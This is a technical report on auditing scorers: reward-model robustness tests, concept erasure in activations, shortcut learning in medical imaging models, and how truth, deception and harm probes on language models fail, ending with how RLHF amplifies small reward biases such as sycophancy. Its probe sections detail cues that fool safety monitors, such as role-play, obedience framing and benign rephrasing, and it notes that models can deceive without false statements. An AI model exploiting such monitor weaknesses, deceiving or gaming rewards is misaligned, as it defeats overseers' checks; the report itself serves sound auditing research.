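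Zang and colleagues applied ten alterations to 26 reward models. Five changed the prompt, for instance by adding typos, and five rewrote the replies. On ordinary chat, translating the replies significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms lowered that of 20. Adding an irrelevant web link to the prompt lowered the confidence of 13, while lengthening the replies did so for only 4. According to the paper's text, 21 models failed on both prompts and replies, but its detailed results mark only 15.

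The length result doesn't show that the other 22 models are free of length bias. If both replies become longer and each gains 2 points, the gap between them stays the same and so does the confidence. RATE would detect this length bonus. The translation and synonym results are also ambiguous, because a clumsy synonym can make a good reply worse, and a good reward model should then be less confident in that reply.

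The test also counts only drops in confidence as failures. When the replies were reformatted with headings and lists, one of the Skywork reward models' confidence in the better reply rose, with an effect size of −0.49, a larger change than many of the drops that counted as failures. An auditor who wants to know whether formatting matters at all should test for changes in both directions.

To see whether these failures affect training, Zang and colleagues used five low-risk and five high-risk reward models to train two chatbots each, one on ordinary data and one on altered prompts and replies. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse the second chatbot did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing reward models from the two extremes probably makes the correlation look stronger than it would be across all 26 models.

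### Erasing an attribute from the activations

Some attributes are hard to edit in the input, such as which hospital took an X-ray. An auditor can instead remove the attribute from the scorer's activations and let the rest of the network run as usual.

In the simplest case, the attribute lies along a single direction. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, erasing it from the activations h gives

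h′ = h − (u·h)u.

In the earlier example, the reward head has weights (2, −1) and length lies along (1, 2). A short reply at (1.5, 0.5) and a long one at (2.5, 2.5) both score 2.5. Erasing the length direction moves both to (1, −0.5), which also scores 2.5, so length did not affect the score. If the weights were (2, 1), the replies would score 3.5 and 7.5 before the erasure and both would score 1.5 after it, so the 4-point gap would have come from length.

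Attributes usually occupy more than one direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe for the attribute, erases the probe's direction, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. LEACE, a later method, replaces the series of probes with a formula for the smallest change to the activations that gives every group the same average, which is enough to prevent any linear probe from doing better than guessing.

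In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict words. They erased one property at a time from BERT's final activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any erasure, it was right about 94% of the time.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
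|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing any large set of directions can damage a network, so the last column serves as a control. Erasing part of speech did far more harm than removing the same number of random directions, which suggests that BERT uses that information. A probe could easily read the start of a phrase, but erasing it did no harm. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions would ruin its performance almost regardless of which ones were removed.

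In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the network back the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its final step. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for part of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing the relations had also removed other information.

Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much damage erasing the property did. A property that seems unused may still matter in an earlier layer or on a slightly different task. When the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its original training, erasing information about where a phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 points for erasing random directions.

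### When erasure removes the target

Erasure gives a false alarm if the probe for the side attribute also relies on the target. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that the probe can do this even when the attribute's own features identify it perfectly.

Suppose a pneumonia scorer has two activations. The first, m, is +1 for patients with pneumonia and −1 for the others. The second, g, is positive for X-rays from hospital A and negative for those from hospital B. The score equals m, so it does not depend on g.

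| Patient | m | g | Score before erasure | Score after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, hospital A (common) | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| No pneumonia, hospital B (common) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| No pneumonia, hospital A (rare) | −1 | +3 | −1 | −2 |
| Pneumonia, hospital B (rare) | +1 | −3 | +1 | +2 |

A probe that uses only g identifies the hospital every time, and the closest patients are 1 unit from its decision boundary. A probe that weights m and g equally is also right every time, and every patient is 1.41 units from its boundary. Many training methods would produce the second probe because its margin is wider. Erasing its direction turns the score m into 0.5m − 0.5g, which no longer separates the two common kinds of patient, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the scorer had relied on the hospital.

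Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem by testing classifiers that had no reason to use the side attribute, because it never varied in their training data. One classifier decided whether two sentences contradicted each other, and the side attribute was the presence of negation words such as "never". Erasing that attribute should have made no difference, but INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever the attribute and the target were correlated in the data used for erasure. On two tasks with tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

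Stopping INLP early can leave a classifier dependent on an attribute it previously ignored. In an artificial task, the target was whether a sentence contained a number word, and the side attribute was the sentence's length. The two agreed in 80% of examples. The original classifier ignored length, but by the time INLP had begun to reduce accuracy, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

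LEACE can also alter a scorer that ignores the attribute, even though it doesn't train a probe. Suppose the activations are a reply's quality q and length l, with a correlation of 0.6, and the score is q. To remove all linear information about length, LEACE has to replace q with q − 0.6l. This erasure creates the hidden length penalty described at the start of the report.

Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend trying any erasure method on a scorer known not to use the attribute. If that scorer changes, the method can't be trusted on others. They also propose a test that needs no erasure, using only the examples that go against the usual correlation, such as patients with pneumonia at the hospital where it is rare:

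spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy of the scorer) / (accuracy of a clean scorer)|.

A clean scorer is one trained on data in which the attribute is constant. If the scorer being tested is correct on 60% of these examples and a clean scorer is correct on 80%, the result is 0.25.

### The dispute over medical images

Medical researchers disagree about what follows when a disease model's activations reveal a patient's race, sex or age. The preprint *Reading Race* concluded that such models were likely to use racial cues in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues dispute this inference in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021).

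They froze several networks, trained a new final layer on each to predict race from chest X-rays, and measured the AUC for each group:

| What the network had learned before | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Objects in everyday photos | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

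Features from a network never trained on X-rays predicted race about as well as features from a network trained to detect disease. General image features are evidently enough to predict race, so the result doesn't show that disease training added any information about it. The result also can't show whether the disease score depends on race, because two tasks can use the same features with quite different weights.

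Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that the disease model used race or sex. They saw no obvious separation by either along the direction in the model's activations that best separated sick from healthy patients. When they resampled the test patients so that racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, the gaps in error rates largely disappeared for the label "no finding". However, the model was still worse at detecting pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the model used race but could not rule out a weak effect.

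In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of models and compared how well a new final layer could predict age, race or sex with how much the models' error rates differed between groups. Models from which these attributes were easier to predict also tended to be less fair, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the combinations they report. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found a similar pattern in a large chest X-ray model, which encoded more about race than radiologists could tell and had larger gaps between groups than the radiologists did. Neither finding proves that race or age affects the diagnosis, since something else about a model's training could increase both the demographic information it encodes and the gaps.

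### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how much a network learned about age. They trained networks to detect effusion and added a second output that predicted age. Strengthening the training signal from this output made the activations more informative about age, and reversing it made them less informative. They trained 125 networks for each dataset, using five random seeds at each of 25 signal strengths.

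For each network, they measured how accurately a new final layer could predict age and how much the rates of correct and false alarms varied with age. They summarised this variation as a slope s, where performance changes by a factor of about e^(10s) per decade of life. A slope of 0.02 means a change of about 22% per decade. If age acts as a shortcut, networks that predict age less accurately should be fairer, so age error and unfairness should be negatively correlated.

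| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age error and unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased on purpose | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Balanced | Removed | +0.12 | 0.22 |

The amount of information a network contained about age did not determine how fair it was. Among networks whose age predictions were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average disparity was 1.6% per decade for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data. This helps to reconcile the two sides of the dispute. When models learn the same task from the same data, those that reveal more about age may well be less fair, but the amount a single model reveals is weak evidence of whether it uses age.

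Brown and colleagues also found evidence of a shortcut through race in a model that detects enlarged hearts. Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate. A skin-disease model gave a different result. In its data, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model's activations contained information about age, and its error rates for acne varied with age. Yet the correlation between age error and unfairness was −0.18, with a p-value of 0.075, so Brown and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as acne looking different in older patients. That correlation is close to the −0.22 they treated as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so the two cases differ less than their interpretations suggest.

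In shortcut testing, the auditor tests a family of retrained networks instead of the finished scorer, so the results apply to the training method. The test doesn't estimate the size of the shortcut's effect, and it would miss a shortcut that harms all age groups equally.

### Erasure in finished X-ray models

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 24 patient attributes on six existing networks. They removed the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, retrained a linear classifier for each of ten X-ray findings, and measured how far the AUC fell.

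| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | Average fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | < 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read and had almost no effect. Heart failure was harder to read and had the largest effect, but it is an expected correlate because it often causes fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. How strongly an attribute was associated with a finding explained 51% of the variation in the results. Some of this may reflect the problem Kumar and colleagues identified, since removing an attribute closely related to a finding also removes information about the finding.

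The classifiers were retrained after each removal, so the experiment shows how much they need the information. This can differ from how much the original classifiers used it, because a retrained classifier may replace a removed shortcut with another feature. The removal was also only linear, and a more powerful probe could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on five attributes with a nonlinear method, the order of the effects stayed the same, though sex and race now had small effects.

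Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered the AUC by 0.026 but did not narrow the performance gaps between the sexes or between age groups. Erasing the attributes that most affect accuracy may therefore not make performance more equal, so an overseer who wants equal performance has to measure it directly.

### Choosing a test

Any of these tests can give a false alarm, so an auditor should first try it on data with a known answer. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 12 automatic shortcut detectors on artificial activations that contained no shortcut, and three of them reported one every time. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms but missed weak shortcuts, which only five detectors flagged. Many of the detectors check only whether activations differ between groups, so their agreement can show that a scorer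 carries an attribute but not that it uses the attribute.

| Test | What a positive result supports | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | Someone can read the attribute from the scorer | The score may not depend on it |
| Comparison with one rewrite | The score responds to something in the rewrite | The rewriter may have changed other things |
| RATE | Adding the attribute changes the score by a certain average amount | Rewriting errors may depend on the direction of the rewrite |
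| Reward Auditor | An alteration makes the scorer less confident in the better reply | A bonus given to both replies goes unnoticed |
| Erasure from a fixed scorer, with a random control | The later layers use the erased directions | Those directions may also contain the target |
| Erasure followed by retraining | The target is harder to predict without the erased information | The original scorer may have used different information |
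| Shortcut testing | In this training setup, unfairness depends on how strongly networks represent the attribute | It gives neither the size of the effect nor a verdict on one finished scorer |

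## Auditing probes that claim to detect truth, deception or harm

Auditors use probes to inspect other scorers, but developers also use probes as scorers. A probe on a language model's activations might flag false statements, deceptive replies or requests for help with a cyberattack. The probe's output is then the score being audited, and the target is truth, deception or harm.

### How a difference between examples becomes a score

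The simplest deception probe takes a language model's average activations on a set of deceptive texts and subtracts the average on a set of honest ones. As *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) defines it,

w = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest),

where each μ is one of the two averages. The developer flags any text whose score, w·h, is above a threshold.

Subtraction cancels only what the two sets have in common. If feature i has direction dᵢ and average strength aᵢ in the deceptive texts and bᵢ in the honest ones, then w is roughly the sum of (aᵢ − bᵢ)dᵢ. Every feature whose average strength differs between the two sets therefore contributes to the score, even if it has nothing to do with deception.

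Suppose a probe reads two activations. The first is 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one. The second is 3 if the prompt asks for role-play and 0 if it doesn't. All the deceptive training texts are role-played falsehoods, with activations (1, 3), and all the honest ones are true statements without role-play, with activations (0, 0). The probe is then w = (1, 3), which gives the deceptive texts a score of 10 and the honest ones 0, so a threshold of 5 separates them perfectly. But the probe flags a true line in a play, which has activations (0, 3) and scores 9, and misses a lie told outside role-play, which has activations (1, 0) and scores 1.

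Logistic regression can give less weight to a feature that doesn't help separate the sets, but it can't distinguish between two features that always occur together. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes whose training data had this problem, because the true answer was always the one the prompt prescribed. The activations did contain information about truth, and a probe trained on mixed contexts could read it perfectly.

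### Contrast-consistent search

A developer can label only statements that people can check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this limit by finding truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has three steps:

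1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activations for both. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the last word.
3. Train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all questions of

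L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five language models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrong answers in the prompts to mislead the models. One model's accuracy then fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on it rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method seemed to find what a model represented as true, even when the model's output was false.

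Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the two conditions in the loss, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies them. For example, suppose e is 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = e and p⁻ = 1 − e has a first term of [e − e]² = 0 and a second term of min(e, 1 − e)² = 0, the lowest possible loss. Using a slightly corrected loss, they also proved that for any probe and any chosen set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss. The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe could produce their outputs from a real model's activations.

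Experiments showed that training does find some of them. Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In many training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, the probe sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

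Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random word with a more realistic distraction, a sentence saying whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. Alice's opinion was also random, and CCS predicted it instead of the review's sentiment, much as ELK's human simulator reports what a person would believe. They note that the probe could have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, without representing her opinion.

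In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice identifying the topics of other texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which Alice got wrong on purpose out of dislike for capitalism. It did not give Alice's opinion of the text in question. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS runs gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. Those runs did well on other topics, so the method had not failed altogether.

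The random words and the stated opinions also interfered with two standard methods that ignore consistency, principal component analysis and clustering, though the implied opinion interfered less. CCS and principal component analysis agreed with each other more often than their accuracies would predict. This suggests that CCS mostly finds whatever difference is most prominent in the activations, and that the consistency condition adds little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the second step of CCS removes only the most prominent difference between the two texts, and the next most prominent one need not be knowledge either. Probes trained with labels did well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, because the labels showed which difference mattered.

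### Negated statements

Labels are not always enough. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on a language model's activations for simple true and false statements on several topics. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the results for one of the three layers they tried:

| Topic of the test | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on negations from the other topic |
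|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Companies | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right on about 18% of negated scientific facts, since it would be wrong wherever it had been right on the original statement. The real probes were more accurate than that, but less accurate than a probe for truth would be. CCS did no better than they did, with an accuracy of 50% to 57%. In the last layer, it gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated statements an average of 0.04, so it had learned to detect negation.

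These results describe the language models of 2023, and negation is now a smaller problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes on Llama-2-7B failed to generalize to negated statements on all six topics tested, while probes on the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct succeeded on all six. The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on layers 4 to 10 classified almost all ordinary statements correctly but got almost all negated ones wrong, while probes on the middle layers handled both. A developer who chose the earliest layer with high accuracy on ordinary statements would therefore have ended up with a probe that fails on negation.

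Levinstein and Herrmann also make a broader objection, independent of negation, that people can label only clear-cut statements, and many concepts coincide with truth on those statements. These include "true and commonly believed", "true and can be easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community". Requiring consistency doesn't exclude them either, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't both always add up to 1.

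Truth probes also differ in how well they work on kinds of truth they weren't trained on. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the directions for different tasks were at right angles, and concluded that there is no universal truth direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four. A probe trained on sycophantic lies did not work on those five types, and one trained on lies in which expectations were reversed had an AUC of about 0.28, well below guessing. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. A general truth direction can therefore exist even if no single dataset is enough to find it.

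### Truth, obedience and role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier probes on cases where truth and its usual companions come apart. They had three language models answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and again as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This gave 8,916 answers. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

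In the original data, every true answer followed an assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. The true answer was also the more probable text in 83% of pairs. To separate these cues from truth, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character prompt, where the false answer is the natural one.

They built three further tests, each of which sets truth against a single rival:

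- **Likelihood:** the prompt contains a game that awards points for wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable.
- **Character's belief:** the prompt describes a character called Nora who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't ask the model to agree.
- **Obedience:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

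These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
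| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The five older probes have similar scores in the first column but very different ones in the others. All five did worse than guessing on the obedience test. A large dataset didn't help, since the probe with an AUC of 0.03 was trained on almost 130,000 replies, by far the most.

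The new probe was also trained on simple true and false statements, but with added questions that came with an order to answer wrongly, such as "always answer with No" when the right answer is yes. In those examples, a truthful answer is unlikely and disobeys the order. The probe's perfect results on the likelihood and obedience tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The result with the same character prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. The probe did worst on fictional characters, such as a wizard from Harry Potter, for whom its AUC was 0.89.

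### Honest texts that set off deception probes

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B, one using instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other using characters with a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues ran both probes on texts they considered honest because nobody was trying to deceive anyone, so every alarm counted as a false positive.

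Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of sarcastic remarks, answers in a game of "Wrong Answers Only", and lines that an actor recited from a script. They did better on translations and paraphrases of deceptive dialogue and on remarks by a visiting alien, flagging fewer than 36%. The probe trained on characters flagged 96% of statements by a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, while the other probe flagged 4%. The probes seem to respond to falsehood, role-play or deception as a subject, in proportions that depend on their training data. The tests cover only two probes on one language model, so the rates may not hold for others.

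The two audits label similar texts in opposite ways. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false claim as a lie that a good probe should flag, because a user could still come to believe it, while Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false claim as honest. A probe trained on characters with a reason to lie therefore does well in one audit and badly in the other, even though it behaves much the same way in both. Neither definition is wrong, but a developer has to choose one before anyone can count the probe's errors.

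A true statement can also be deceptive. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models can reliably deceive without saying anything false. A perfect truth probe would score such statements as true, so its accuracy at detecting lies is weak evidence of its accuracy at detecting deception.

### Probes for harmful requests

Harmful training prompts usually come from benchmarks, which have recognisable styles. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to separate benchmark prompts from ordinary instructions, then tested them on the same prompts with the harmful content removed. With one set of ordinary instructions, accuracy on four benchmarks was at least 99% for the original prompts but between 18% and 37% for the harmless versions, most of which the probes still flagged as harmful. The paper attributes this to the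 way the prompts phrase instructions and to certain trigger words.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about probes for Google's language model, notes that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble common requests about defending against one, which makes the harmful requests harder to identify. It also found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. It still considers probes a cost-effective safeguard, but these problems are a reason to test a probe on the kinds of inputs it will receive in use.

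*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) uses a stricter test, with pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. It checks whether a probe ranks the harmful request higher and whether the original threshold still falls between the two. A probe can pass the first check and fail the second. If a harmless question about a poison scores 6 and a harmful one scores 7, the probe ranks them correctly, but a threshold of 4 flags both. An AUC measures only the ranking, so an auditor should also report how many harmless requests exceed the threshold.

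### Finding flaws in the probing data

Many of these errors begin in the training data, which an auditor can check before testing the probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 datasets, some using a language model's activations and others using features from sparse autoencoders. The features didn't make the probes consistently more accurate, even with little data or noisy labels. But many of the features had names, so the researchers could see what a probe relied on.

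In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a single feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The probes read activations at the last token, so they could separate the texts by how they ended without detecting anything else about the writing.

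Another dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it differed from the labels were in fact ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the models' majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the feature was more accurate than a probe that had been trained on the labels and had learned some of their errors.

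In a third case, the feature was relevant but too narrow. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in French ones.

An auditor can find such flaws without an autoencoder. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe for AI-written text on 2.8 million tokens of other text, its highest scores were also on punctuation. Reading the sentences where an ordinary grammar probe disagreed with the labels also revealed the labelling errors. The automatic descriptions of autoencoder features can mislead too. A feature that identified Italian subjects almost perfectly was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

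### A table of rival concepts

An auditor can combine these tests into one procedure. A rival is any concept other than the probe's target that could explain the probe's success.

1. Define the target closely enough to settle hard cases, such as a false statement in a role-play.
2. List the rivals. Start with everything that differs between the two sets of training examples, then add neighbouring concepts, such as falsehood for a deception probe, and cues that have misled similar probes.
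3. For each rival, collect four equal groups of texts: target and rival both present, only the target present, only the rival present, and neither present.
4. Keep the probe and its threshold fixed, and record the share of each group it flags.
5. Calculate two accuracies on the same texts, one using the target as the right answer and one using the rival.

Let a, b, c and d be the shares flagged in the four groups, in the order above. Then

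accuracy for the target = (a + b + (1 − c) + (1 − d)) / 4,

accuracy for the rival = (a + (1 − b) + c + (1 − d)) / 4.

Because the groups are equal, the rival is unrelated to the target. A perfect probe therefore scores 100% on the target and 50% on every rival, and the auditor doesn't have to work out how much correlation to expect.

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a deception probe that was 96% accurate on test data similar to its training data. Each group has 100 texts.

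| Rival | Flagged: deceptive, with rival | Flagged: deceptive, without rival | Flagged: honest, with rival | Flagged: honest, without rival | Accuracy for deception | Accuracy for rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 98% | 40% | 80% | 2% | 64% | 84% |
| False statement | 95% | 35% | 85% | 5% | 60% | 85% |
| Fraud as a topic | 94% | 78% | 34% | 6% | 83% | 61% |
| Disobeying an instruction | 92% | 88% | 12% | 8% | 90% | 52% |

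This probe is better at detecting role-play and false statements than at detecting deception. It responds somewhat to fraud as a topic. There is no sign that it relies on disobedience, since an accuracy of 52% on 400 texts could easily be chance.

The first two rows may reflect the same fault, since role-played texts often contain false statements. To separate the two, the auditor can keep the share of false statements the same in all four role-play groups. The auditor should also report how often the probe flags each group, because the accuracies can hide an effect. For example, suppose a probe flags 98% of deceptive texts with the rival and 60% without it, but 2% of honest texts with the rival and 40% without it. Its accuracy for the rival is exactly 50%, even though the rival changes how often it flags both kinds of text.

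If a probe is meant to detect lying, and a lie has to be false, then the group of lies without a false statement is empty by definition. The auditor can still measure false alarms on honest mistakes. The labels also need to separate lies from ignorance. In the lie data from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

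The table applies to one version of the language model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares ways to recheck a fixed probe after a developer updates the model. Estimating the false-alarm rate at the existing threshold on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of the damaging updates. Checking only the probe's ranking missed most of them. A general test for changes in the activations also caught most of them, but it flagged about half of the harmless updates too.

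A probe can pass every test in the table and still fail because of a rival explanation that nobody listed. On Gemma 4, the probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on von Klinski and colleagues' tests for likelihood, obedience and the character's belief. But its AUC was 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

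## Judging which correlates matter once the score is optimised

These tests may give an auditor dozens of correlates, most of them weak. Their importance depends on how people use the score. If someone only reads the score, an attribute that adds 0.2 points misleads them by 0.2 points. But if a developer trains a chatbot to raise the score, the chatbot can learn to put that attribute in most of its replies.

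### How training multiplies a small bonus

Training against a reward model usually balances two aims, raising the reward and staying close to the base model, which is the language model as it was before this training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the policy that strikes this balance best. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each reply y to a prompt x, and the best one is

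π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(βr(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here π₀ is the base model's policy, r is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The pressure β is higher when the developer puts a smaller penalty on departures from the base model.

Suppose 1% of the base model's replies contain a phrase that adds 0.2 points to each reply's score, and these replies are otherwise like the rest. The formula then multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(0.2β).

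| Pressure β | Odds multiplied by | Replies with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 25 | 148 | 60% |

If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the phrase's correlation with the score before training is only 0.02, so an auditor who ranked findings by correlation would put it near the bottom. A pressure of 25 is realistic because it corresponds to the penalty that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used to train chatbots in *A Long Way to Go*, although training may stop before it reaches the formula's optimum.

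Training multiplies a reply's relative odds by exp(βr), where r is its reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) separates the reward into a true part, q, and a spurious part, s. Since r = q + s, exp(βr) = exp(βq) × exp(βs), so the spurious part multiplies the odds by its own factor. Its effect depends on how s varies among replies of the same true quality, which is also the variation an auditor checks for excess information.

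An attribute the base model hardly ever produces may stay rare. If the phrase appears in one reply in a million, multiplying its odds by 148 leaves it in about 0.015% of replies. But developers often start a new round of training from the last model or its outputs. Three rounds with the same multiplier would put the phrase in about 77% of replies.

### Average scores and top scores

For any attribute a reply either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues derive the exact change in its frequency:

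change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the attribute's frequency in the base model, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) over replies with and without it. At low pressure, the attribute spreads if replies that have it score higher on average. At high pressure, the few highest-scoring replies can decide the outcome.

Suppose a user states a false belief. Replies that correct it always score 1, while replies that agree with it score 0 in 95% of cases and 4 in the other 5%, for an average of 0.2. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(β × score) over replies that agree and replies that correct. At β = 0.5, m₁ is 1.32 and m₀ is 1.65, so training makes agreement rarer. At β = 2, m₁ is 150 and m₀ is 7.4, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 20. An auditor who compared only the average scores would have wrongly predicted that agreement becomes rarer at β = 2 as well.

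Some developers leave the base model unchanged and use the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of N replies. If a share U of the base model's replies score no higher than a given reply, this selection multiplies the reply's probability by NU^(N−1). With N = 16, a reply at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, and one at the median is almost never picked.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they used public reward models to score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, selecting from more candidates made agreement more common, and on the others it made agreement rarer. Comparing the averages therefore predicted the direction of the change without any training.

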